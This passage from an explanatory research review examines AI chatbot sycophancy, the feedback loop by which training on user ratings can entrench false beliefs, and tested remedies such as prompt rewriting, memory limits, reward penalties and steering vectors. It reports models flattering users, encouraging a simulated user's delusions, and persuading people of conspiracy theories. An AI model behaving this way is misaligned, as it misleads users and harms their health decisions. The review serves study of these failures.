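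To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues made pairs of identical copies of three models. They trained one copy in each pair on simulated feedback from a group that was 90% Democratic and the other on simulated feedback from one that was 90% Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model, and in every run the differences on average matched the politics of the feedback. With weaker training, the copies of two of the models differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. The researchers deliberately made the groups extreme, and they did not test whether real users would notice these differences and switch chatbots because of them.

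In a single run with a very small model, pooling feedback from both groups largely prevented the split, cutting the share of questions with different answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. But pooling doesn't correct a mistake that both groups make. It also makes the system more like the one in Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, where everyone learns from a single adviser that has learned from all of them.

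### Has anyone observed a full cycle?

Nobody has publicly reported tracing one false belief through the full cycle in a deployed chatbot, from users into their ratings, through retraining, and back to users.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts both involved training on users' reactions, but no public data show what users believed before or after. Glickman and Sharot measured people's judgments before and after one round of the loop, but their study didn't use a chatbot or include a second round of training.

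Some writers nevertheless treat the cycle as established. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound across generations of models because biased answers shape people's decisions, which then enter the training data. The essay supports the first step with hiring experiments in which people adopted a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly. Such decisions could plausibly enter the training data, but the experiments didn't test whether they do.

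A company could test the whole cycle by training two versions of a chatbot, one with users' ratings and one without, assigning them to users at random, and measuring specific beliefs over several months. It would then retrain the first version on its own users' ratings, retrain the second without ratings, and repeat the measurements. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension to change the answers people see. This would show how the answers affect users, but the researchers would need the company's cooperation to learn how users' reactions affect the next model.

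## What weakens the loop?

Breaking one link in the cycle is enough to weaken it. Marta can phrase her message differently. A developer can change the chatbot's instructions, memory or training, and a company can refuse to release a model that agrees too readily. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on models, so they know how the answers change but seldom whether people end up with fewer false beliefs.

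### Asking instead of telling

Marta could ask whether her painkiller builds up in the body instead of saying that it does. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They began with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable points about medicine, mental health, relationships and hobbies. A language model turned each question into ten assertions with the same content, from plain statements to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them all, and two of these models graded every answer from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

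Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer was. "I believe" led to slightly more sycophancy than "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then tested three ways to reduce sycophancy when the user makes an assertion. The table shows how much each one lowered the odds of a higher sycophancy score, calculated from the study's estimates.

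| Remedy | Reduction in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Having the model rewrite the assertion as a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Having a separate model rewrite it and pass on the question | 81% |

These figures may overstate the benefit of rewriting. A neutral question contains no opinion to agree with, so a reply to it can hardly be rated as excessively agreeable. If the graders saw the rewritten question instead of the assertion, part of the improvement comes from how the scale works. The questions also had no clear answers, so the study can't show that the replies became more accurate.

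Rewriting a message can also remove useful information. If a program turns Marta's message into "Do painkillers cause tiredness?", the question leaves out her belief that she is being poisoned, so the chatbot can't address that fear or the article that caused it.

A prompt phrased as a question can still ask for confirmation, as in Germani and Spitale's example, "Climate change is exaggerated, right?" They want schools and other educators to teach people about confirmation bias, chatbots' tendency to follow a prompt's framing, and wordings that invite disagreement. They don't test this advice in an experiment, and they concede that many users don't notice when their prompt already contains the conclusion. The people who most need the advice may therefore be the least likely to use it, which is an argument for having the product rewrite prompts itself.

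Bo and colleagues' pilot sessions provide a little evidence from human users that neutral questions help. Students who asked them gave the sycophantic chatbot nothing to agree with.

### Telling the model not to agree

An instruction such as "do not be sycophantic" costs a developer almost nothing, but its effect varies between models. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested it on six models with contested questions from debate websites, such as whether video games make children smarter. They added a hint towards "yes" or towards "no" and calculated

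S = log₁₀ [P(model says yes, given a hint towards yes) / P(model says yes, given a hint towards no)]

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. If the hints make no difference, S is zero. If the model says "yes" ten times as often when the user leans that way, S is 1. A negative score means that the model tends to answer against the hint.

The instruction brought sycophancy closer to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It was least effective when the hints sounded most certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

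Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with a five-step procedure, which they taught the models with ten worked examples. The model states what the user is suggesting, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, gives the answer it would reach if it ignored the user, and then decides. For the most confident hints, Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Before the procedure, it said "yes" about 25 times as often when the user leaned toward "yes". Afterwards, it said "yes" about 5% more often.

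The procedure can go too far, as it did with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's average score was already slightly negative, at −0.06, and the procedure lowered it to about −0.23. At that score, the model answers "yes" only about 59% as often when the user hints at "yes" as when the user hints at "no". A user would find such a model contrary, and its answers would still depend on what the user thinks.

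A model that said "yes" to everything would score zero, so a score of zero does not mean that the answers are right. Because these questions have no agreed answers, the test can show that a model ignores hints but not that it answers well. The models also had to give a one-word final answer, which leaves no room for the hedging and selective emphasis that can mislead people in longer replies.

*Pushback in a Haystack* tested a simpler method on 500 requests for reading material per model and language, making each reply begin with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue from there. The models objected to false statements more often, and in English some objected as often as when a user asked outright whether the statement was true. But some of the extra objections were to correct statements.

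The phrase also made mixed and hedged replies less common but did not eliminate them. Such replies had done little to correct English and German speakers. The researchers did not show the altered replies to people.

### Limiting what the chatbot remembers

Stored notes about the user can make a chatbot more agreeable, as Jain and colleagues found with their students' memory profiles. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports the same pattern across five models and three memory systems. Models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from a conversation.

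The paper proposes including the chatbot's own replies in the memory system's input, or using a summary of the history. Including the replies might help. If the notes record that Marta believes her painkiller is poisoning her but omit the reply that explained why it isn't, her next conversation begins with the claim and no correction. Using a summary seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' results, unless the harm there came from the instruction to personalise rather than from the summary itself.

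A chatbot could also leave some memories out of its answers. *PersistBench* (2026) stores clearly false or extreme views in a model's memory and then asks an open question that doesn't request the user's point of view. Models often repeated the stored view without being pressed to. A developer could keep such beliefs out of the context when someone asks a factual question.

Deleting all memory would be safer in this respect but would also discard important facts. If Marta once mentioned a kidney disease, a chatbot without that memory might tell her that her usual dose is safe when it isn't. Deletion also isn't always necessary, since memory made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 in Jain and colleagues' tests. All of this evidence comes from models' answers, so it doesn't show whether users of a chatbot with less memory hold fewer false beliefs.

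### Training on examples where the user's opinion is irrelevant

Developers can also try to train sycophancy out of a model. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt, which used artificial examples that each paired a claim with a known answer and a user's opinion about it. The opinion was right in some examples and wrong in others, so the model could succeed only by ignoring it. The researchers first removed the claims that the model could not judge on its own, because otherwise training would have rewarded guessing.

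After a short round of this training, Google's Flan-PaLM models were up to 10% less likely to repeat a user's opinion on questions without a correct answer. Before the training, the models rejected obviously wrong sums when the user gave no opinion, but often accepted them when the user claimed to agree with them. The larger models mostly stopped doing this after the training.

Wei and colleagues did not test whether the trained models would still agree with a user who was right about a sum. They tried to, but the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise correct sums even without a user's opinion. Recognising that 49 + 48 is not two million is easier than recognising that it is 97. Without this test, the experiment can't rule out that the models had partly learned to disagree regardless of whether the user was right. All the tests used one prompt format, and the models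 are now several generations old.

### Changing what training rewards

Training on artificial examples does not change the reward model, so if raters still favour agreement, the next round of RLHF can bring the sycophancy back. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, changed the reward. They trained a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic answers. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to pick the best of several answers. This made the selected answers less sycophantic in several open models.

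The experiment is a practical version of the penalty that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived mathematically, and it too works only as well as its detector. Picking among a few answers optimizes against the detector much less than reinforcement learning does, so the result may not hold in full training.

Developers have also replaced some human ratings with judgments by a model that follows written principles, a method introduced in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then compares pairs of answers to produce preference data. Developers can include an explicit principle against endorsing a user's mistake. A model judging answers about Marta's painkiller may also draw on more medical knowledge than a hurried annotator has.

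But the method was designed to make models less harmful, and it doesn't necessarily make them less sycophantic. Claude 2's reward model was trained partly on AI judgments, and it still sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to truthful ones. The judging model may tend to accept a user's framing, just as the model it judges does.

Independent human raters might also weaken the loop. If people are worst at judging answers to their own messages, a company could ignore Marta's thumbs-up and have a stranger or a pharmacist rate her conversation instead. Each rating would cost far more than a free click, and other people would have to read private conversations. Nobody has tested how much this would help.

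OpenAI took a more direct approach with GPT-5, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal in training, according to the system card published with the model (August 2025). On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are a company's figures for its own product, and they depend on what its graders counted as sycophancy, but they suggest that a developer who sets out to reduce the behaviour can do so on a large scale.

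### Steering a model from the inside

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. They had two small open models answer the same questions under instructions to be sycophantic and under instructions not to be, then subtracted each model's average activity in the second case from its average in the first. Adding this difference to the model's internal activity makes its answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes them less so.

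Subtracting the vector while the model answers also tends to reduce the model's general ability. The researchers preserved more of that ability with "preventative steering", in which they added the sycophancy vector while training a model on data that would normally make it more sycophantic, then removed the vector before using the model. The training changed the model less, apparently because the vector already supplied the sycophancy that the data encouraged. Developers can also use the vector before training to find examples that are likely to make a model sycophantic.

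That last use could help with the training loop, because a company might filter users' ratings this way. But a vector derived from obvious flattery might miss borderline cases, which were enough to teach harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

### Tests that could stop a release

Training may make a model more agreeable, but the change reaches the public only if the company releases that model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases. Anthropic reports sycophancy results in its models' system cards. In October 2025 it also released Petri, a tool that lets outsiders run similar tests. One model plays the user over many turns, and another grades the conversation.

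Such tests can find large differences between chatbots. When researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with delusions, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. The simulated user was the same each time, so the difference must come from the models or the products around them. *DelusionEval* starts from transcripts of people who reported harm, which resemble the situations a release test needs to cover more closely than trivia questions do.

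The choice of test matters because the harmful models that Williams and colleagues trained often did about as well on standard sycophancy tests as they had before that training. The weight a company gives the result also matters. OpenAI set aside its testers' unease about GPT-4o, but a company would find it harder to set aside a limit it had chosen before seeing the engagement figures.

Moore and his colleagues suggest that companies also add filters after release to flag conversations that look like delusional spirals. Stanford University (2026) reports that they see privacy as an obstacle. A person or program would have to monitor very personal conversations. False alarms would also be a problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues estimated that one in 1,300 conversations with Claude is severely distorted. At that rate, a filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would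 raise about 14 false alarms for every real one.

### Models that won't be corrected

Most of these remedies make a model less willing to change its answer, but some answers should change. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, instructions against sycophancy also reduced deference to reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 for the recent commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones, on which the researchers also tried steering.

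Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often users are right when they object. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives in to 60% of mistaken objections and 90% of correct ones, and a remedy lowers these rates to 30% and 50%. The table shows how many conversations out of 100 end with a wrong answer from the chatbot.

| Share of objections that are correct | Wrong answers before the remedy | Wrong answers after the remedy |
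|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 34 |
| 43% | about 39 | about 39 |
| 60% | 30 | 42 |

With these rates, the remedy helps if fewer than about 43% of objections are correct and does harm if more are. As chatbots become more accurate, fewer objections will be correct, so stubbornness should do less damage on average. But it will still hurt users who know more than the chatbot, such as a pharmacist who corrects it about a dose. The pharmacist's case belongs in the bottom row of the table, although Marta's belongs in the top row.

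The remedy would look successful in all three rows if researchers counted only how often a model gives in. Shapira and colleagues want researchers to measure both how well a model resists unsupported claims and how well it accepts reliable ones. They expect that models will need targeted training to tell the two apart. Bhalla and Gligorić are more optimistic, reporting that their five-step procedure did not make models less responsive to genuine evidence. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they do not directly contradict each other. A good test would apply the five-step procedure to questions with known answers and sources of different quality.

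### Talking people out of false beliefs

If a chatbot's answer can strengthen a false belief, a different answer might weaken it. The best evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change their minds, then discussed that evidence with them for three rounds. A control group talked to it about something unrelated.

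The conversations reduced participants' belief in their theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the participants who had believed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards it. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and judged almost all of them true.

This effect is larger and lasts longer than those of most of the other remedies, and the researchers measured it in people. A chatbot can therefore do more than refrain from agreeing. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the chatbot had a clear instruction to argue against them. Marta chooses when to start and end a conversation. If the first correction annoys her, she may close the window before the third round or try another chatbot.

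The same persuasive ability can also strengthen belief in conspiracies. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, instructed to argue either for or against it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version had similar effects, so the safeguards made little difference. People also rated the chatbot more highly when it argued for the conspiracy, and trusted AI more afterward.

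These participants began with no firm view and the chatbot tried to persuade them, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has suggested. But the ratings still raise a concern about the training loop. If people prefer the conversation that misled them, training on their ratings will reward chatbots for misleading people.

In the same research, a second conversation that corrected the false claims undid the increase in belief. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Such theories are probably hard to defend with true statements alone, but a belief like Marta's is easier to support that way because painkillers do have side effects. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, spirals were less common when chatbots stated only facts or when users expected flattery, but neither change eliminated them.

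### What users will accept

A remedy that works in a test can still fail if people don't want the result. People in several experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them, so a company that makes its chatbot more honest may lose users to one that doesn't. After complaints about GPT-5 at its release, OpenAI announced a warmer version within days and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

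A company can plausibly add warmth without adding agreement, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results are a reason to check. A colder tone alone would not help much. Cinoo Lee, one of Cheng's co-authors, told reporters that tone had made no difference and that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions" (WTOP News, *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users*, 2026). Bo and colleagues' small experiment hints that tact could make corrections acceptable, but *Pushback in a Haystack* found that readers often miss corrections that are too soft.

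Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. In this mode, users could pick a role for the chatbot, such as a "concierge" that carries out requests or a "coach" that challenges them. The chatbot would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. This respects people's freedom and might prevent some complaints about coldness. But they did not test the proposal in an experiment, and it would do least for people who are already sure of a false belief and see no reason to ask for a challenge.

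The chatbot also has to treat being overruled on a decision differently from being overruled on a fact. Marta is entitled to stop taking her painkiller, and the chatbot can help her plan how to manage without it, even if it doesn't agree that the painkiller was poisoning her.
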